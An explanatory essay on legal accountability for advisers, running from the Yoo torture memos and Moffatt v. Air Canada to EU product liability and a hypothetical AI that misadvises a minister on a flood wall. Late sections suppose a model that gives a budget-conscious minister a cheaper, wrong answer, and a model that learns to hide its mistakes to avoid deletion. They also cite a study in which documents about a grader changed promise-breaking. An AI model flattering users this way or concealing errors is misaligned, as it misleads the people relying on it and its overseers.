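In April 2002 the CIA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel how far the law against torture restricted its interrogators. The agency was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it described as one of al-Qaeda's most senior members. On 1 August the office replied with two memos. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, did most of the drafting, and Jay Bybee, its head, signed both.

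One memo interpreted the torture statute in general terms and concluded that a technique was torture only if it caused damage on the level of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of a significant body function. The other, a classified memo, approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

Yoo and Bybee could not order anyone to interrogate a prisoner. But officials treat the office's opinions as authoritative, and an opinion that something is legal helps protect the people who do it. In 2009 the attorney general, Eric Holder, said the department would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and stayed within the legal advice. The lawyers' de facto power came partly from this protection.

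The *Washington Post* obtained the general memo in June 2004, and a congressman asked the Justice Department's ethics office to investigate. In July 2009, after an investigation of almost five years, the office found both men guilty of professional misconduct. JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010) quotes its findings of "intentional professional misconduct" by Yoo and "reckless disregard" of his duty by Bybee. The office planned to refer both men to the state bars, which license lawyers and can suspend them.

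David Margolis, a senior Justice Department official, overruled the ethics office's finding of misconduct in January 2010. His *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010) argued that misconduct means breaking a known and unambiguous duty, and that the ethics office had held the lawyers to a higher standard. The rules that bound the two lawyers forbade them to give incorrect advice knowingly or recklessly. The rules also required competence, but a lawyer broke that rule only by making an error serious enough that it could have harmed the client. The client was the government, so harm to Abu Zubaydah did not count. Margolis thought the memos' errors were more than minor but had not put the government at risk.

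Margolis called Yoo's intent "a close question". A former colleague had told investigators that Yoo sincerely believed in very broad presidential power and would have refused to write opinions that conflicted with that belief. Margolis concluded that Yoo had probably not set out to mislead anyone, and found only that Yoo and Bybee had shown poor judgement. They had overstated how certain their conclusions were and said too little about the arguments against them, as chatbots often do.

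It is hard to object to the principle that people should know a rule before anyone punishes them for breaking it. The ethics office had also weakened its case by leaving its usual test for misconduct out of its first two drafts. Margolis left the bars free to act without a referral, but neither Bybee nor Yoo lost his licence. Bybee remained a federal appeals judge and Yoo a law professor.

### Padilla v. Yoo

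José Padilla, an American citizen, spent more than three and a half years in a military prison as a suspected terrorist. He alleged that interrogators had threatened him with death, disrupted his sleep and kept him in extreme isolation. In 2008 he and his mother sued Yoo, whose memos they blamed for his treatment, and eventually asked for one dollar in damages.

A trial judge let the case continue, but in May 2012 an appeals court ended it by granting Yoo qualified immunity (*Padilla v. Yoo*, Fisher 2012). Qualified immunity protects American officials from damages unless the law was so clear at the time that every reasonable official would have known they were breaking it. The court found that in 2001–2003 it was unclear whether a citizen held as an enemy combatant had the same rights as an ordinary prisoner, and whether the treatment Padilla described was torture. The court assumed, without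 deciding, that the treatment was torture. No court tested whether Padilla's allegations were true.

Padilla's separate suit against former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld and other officials had failed in 2011, partly on the same ground. SCOTUSblog's *John Yoo granted legal immunity* (2012) suggested that the Yoo ruling might help insulate virtually all high officials from suits over detention and interrogation. A writer at Lawfare was not surprised by the result but saw a logical leap in how the court separated torture from merely cruel treatment.

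Governments mostly ask for legal advice when the law is unclear. A test that excuses officials whenever the law is unclear therefore protects legal advisers on the questions where their advice matters most.

### Stricter rules for other advisers

American investment advisers have a clearer legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to put their clients' interests first. In 1963 the Supreme Court applied it to a firm that bought shares shortly before recommending them to clients, then sold them when the price rose. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these firms, did not have to prove that the firm meant to harm anyone or that any client had lost money.

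The duty already covers automated advice. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Their automated adviser kept part of each customer's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. The SEC found that Schwab had expected, from its own analysis, that this would leave customers worse off under most market conditions, and had not told them. The duty belonged to the companies, so the SEC did not need to determine what the software intended.

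Doctors, lawyers and engineers can be liable for professional negligence. A patient suing a surgeon has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent one and that this caused the injury. A bad result is not enough, since a patient can die even when the surgeon was careful. A licensing body can also stop a professional from practising. Many people who advise ministers have no licence that could be taken away, and Lindemann needed none to advise Churchill on bombing.

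The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates how the government takes advice from outside groups. An agency that sets up such a group must balance the points of view on it fairly and normally has to open its meetings and papers to the public. If the agency breaks these rules, a court can order it to release the papers and occasionally forbids it to use the advice. In 1994 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped the government from using a scientific panel's report on the Alabama sturgeon, a rare fish, because the panel had not followed the Act. Groups made up entirely of full-time federal officials are exempt. The exemption would cover the "War Council" in which, according to Padilla's complaint, Yoo helped make policy.

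| Rules | Who is liable | What the accuser must show | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline of lawyers | The lawyer | A knowing or reckless breach of a clear duty, or serious incompetence | Reprimand, suspension or loss of licence |
| Damages claims against US officials | The official | A breach of a right that was clearly established at the time | Damages |
| Investment adviser's fiduciary duty | The firm, and sometimes its staff | Disloyal or careless advice, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest | Fines, repayment of profits or a ban |
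| Professional negligence | The professional, and often the employer | A duty of care, careless work and a loss that it caused | Compensation |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | The government agency | Use of an outside group in breach of the rules | A court order |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused to refund part of the fare.

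Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes in British Columbia. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. **Duty of care.** The airline owed one to its customer.
2. **Untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot contradicted the airline's policy.
3. **Negligence.** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
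4. **Reasonable reliance.** Customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The flights would have cost C$979.48 with the reduction, so the airline owed C$650.88, the difference from the price paid. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

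The case is famous partly because it was early. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline also defended itself poorly. It relied on its contract with passengers but did not send the tribunal the relevant terms, and it did not say what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt did not sue whoever had built the chatbot. A company with a clear disclaimer and better lawyers might have won.

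### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A company that sells somebody else's system under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

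The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can make the company disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or its effects is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or effect is likely. A company cannot use its terms and conditions to escape liability.

But the directive lets people claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Companies and ministries cannot claim at all, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, this matters for AI agents that handle money, because JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from one such agent.

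The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction. The court ruled that bad advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. A claimant could reply that the answer is what the software does when it runs, and that software causes damage through what it does. The claimant's argument seems stronger, since the directive would otherwise do little about chatbots, but courts still have to decide.

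Countries are also putting the directive into national law at different speeds. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctant national governments and said that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, and the revised product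 rules already covered some of the same issues. In an interview published a few days before Síkela spoke, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued that fines under that law can punish companies without compensating victims.

In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules for AI, and centre-right members objected to more regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison fits a chatbot that tells someone to take a dangerous dose, but it fits an AI that advises a minister less well, because harm from its advice is harder to trace to its source than an explosion is.

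American claimants are using older laws. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide accuse OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. By February 2026 a California court was coordinating twelve similar cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The closest case to an ordinary claim over bad advice is a Florida pastor's suit. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

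On 13 and 14 October 2026, OpenAI faced 13 new complaints, eight of them from state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states' examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

OpenAI is contesting a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free-speech defence, which the widow of one victim disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence matters for political advice, which American courts protect more strongly than most speech.

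### An AI that misadvises a minister

Suppose a European minister asks an AI how high to build a flood wall. The AI misreads the river records and recommends three metres instead of four. The minister builds the lower wall, and a flood comes over it and damages 2,000 homes and 300 shops.

The homeowners could sue the provider under the revised directive, because they are private individuals with damaged property. The minister's part in the decision would not by itself reduce the provider's liability. The provider would argue that its answer was only information, and that a system for general questions is not defective just because it is sometimes wrong about rivers. The shopkeepers could not use the directive to claim for lost sales or for stock they kept only for business. The ministry could not use it to recover the cost of a new wall either, and would have to rely on its contract with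 the provider, which may limit what the provider owes.

The reasoning in *Moffatt* would not help the ministry much. A bereaved passenger can reasonably trust an airline's website about its own fares, but a minister who has engineers on staff and asks only a chatbot has a much weaker claim to reasonable reliance.

The homeowners could also sue the ministry as the body that deployed the AI. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for policy choices, and US law largely exempts federal agencies' discretionary decisions from such claims. A court can more readily cancel an unlawful decision, but that would help the homeowners only if it happened before the flood.

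A public body may even escape liability for the kind of mistake Air Canada made. In the 1980s Charles Richmond, a retired US Navy welder, asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him out-of-date information, and he lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not have the money, because an official's mistake could not authorise a payment that Congress had not authorised. An American who got the same wrong answer from a government chatbot would probably lose in court too.

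The minister would be hard to sue personally. In England, a claim for misfeasance in public office requires bad faith, such as knowing that an act was unlawful or not caring whether it was. If the minister sincerely believed the chatbot, they would be about as safe as Yoo was. The minister could still lose office if voters or colleagues learned where the three metres had come from.

Officials who rely on an AI for legal advice might face more liability than those who rely on a lawyer. After the interrogation memos, Congress told courts to give weight to an interrogator's good-faith reliance on "advice of counsel". A chatbot is not counsel, so an interrogator who had asked one instead of a lawyer would probably get less protection.

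The stricter rules for human advisers mostly would not apply to an AI adviser. The SEC's rules cover advice about investments, not flood walls. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers committees and similar groups, and a single AI system is not a group. Ten models probably would not be one either, since the Act was written for human members. An agency that replaced an outside panel of engineers with a chatbot could therefore avoid the duties to balance and publish its advice, apart from any duty under record-keeping law. A government could restore some of these duties by contract. It could require the provider to disclose any financial interest in the subject and to pay a fixed sum for each serious error, whether or not anyone sues.

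### Intent and punishment

Yoo escaped a misconduct finding largely because Margolis believed he was sincere. A rule that depends on sincerity is difficult to apply to an AI, though investigators could learn something by questioning it again. Suppose the model recommends a four-metre wall whenever an engineer asks, but a three-metre wall when a minister mentions a tight budget. It can evidently work out the right height, but doesn't give it to someone who would prefer a cheaper wall. This would be strong evidence of bad faith in a person, but in a model it might instead be a crude response to the word "budget". Further tests with other wording could help show which explanation is right.

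Nobody needs to settle that question to compensate the homeowners. Product liability concerns what the product did, and the SEC did not have to prove intent even against people. These rules suit an AI better than rules that require a guilty mind.

Punishing the system itself makes less sense, because an AI has no money or licence to lose. A court or regulator could order the provider to retrain, restrict or delete the model. A rough precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order requiring Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Deletion removes a dangerous system and costs its owner money, but the deleted system can't learn from it.

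The threat of deletion might still influence other models. Højmark and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about what its grader rewarded, which changed how often the model broke a promise. Documents about punishments might also change behaviour. But a model that learned to avoid deletion might become better at hiding its mistakes, as a frightened official might. Retribution also assumes that the system can deserve to suffer, and nobody knows whether any current AI can suffer.

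### Bryson's argument and thinly spread harm

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who studies AI governance, thinks treating an AI as a separate being is the wrong place to start. In a 2024 blog post, Bryson compared AI to a library. Bryson added that if anyone were foolish enough to make an AI a legal person, it would be more like a city or a corporation, which people have governed for millennia. In 2017, Bryson and two legal scholars argued against making AI systems legal persons, partly because people could use them to avoid liability. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would similarly have let the company avoid liability.

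After South Korea's president published Gemini's answer, a journalist asked Bryson how anyone could tell whether a leader was still in control. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replied that this is a problem with any powerful person, whatever tools they use. Bryson argues that the more important leaders' decisions are, the more they need to belong to a network that can hold them to account. Bryson also says leaders should name their sources so others can check them, and that the ordinary rules for sensitive decisions still apply to someone who uses AI.

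Much of the evidence supports Bryson. Rivers and the SEC both found a responsible party without difficulty, and in both cases the company that offered the automated advice had to pay. The comparison with corporations is also limited, because a corporation has assets with which to pay a fine, whereas an AI with legal personality might have none. Its makers could then direct every claimant to an AI that couldn't pay.

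The interrogation memos are a harder case for this argument. Everyone involved was human and the memos became public, but the network Bryson relies on still produced only a finding of poor judgement. Saying that responsibility stays with the people who use an AI does not by itself ensure that any of them will be held accountable.

It is also hard to hold an adviser legally responsible when the harm is spread thinly. If an AI's bad advice on energy prices adds £2 a year to the bills of 10 million households, they pay an extra £20 million a year in total. No household will sue over £2, and a lawful policy that raises prices usually gives nobody a claim anyway.

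Larger losses can be just as difficult to pursue. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10 per cent of 100,000 valid applications for a benefit, and that the rate rises to 12 per cent after they start to rely on an AI's summaries. The AI has caused about 2,000 of the 12,000 wrongful refusals, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of those people is one in six. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that their claim is more likely true than not, as Rivers required of Moffatt. With no other evidence, all 12,000 would lose a claim against the AI's provider.

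They could still appeal the refusals, and would only have to show that they qualified for the benefit. But many people do not appeal, and a successful appeal costs the provider nothing. A regulator or a state attorney general is better placed to act, because they can often rely on the overall pattern instead of proving what happened to each person. Benifei pointed out, though, that a fine does not compensate anybody.

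An AI may offer a way round this that human staff do not. If the department has kept the applications and the original summaries, it can run all 100,000 cases through a corrected system and find the summaries with important changes. Officials who have not seen the first decisions can then decide those cases again. This would not prove what the original officials would have done with a better summary, but it could identify most of the 2,000 people, including those who never suspected the AI had made a mistake.
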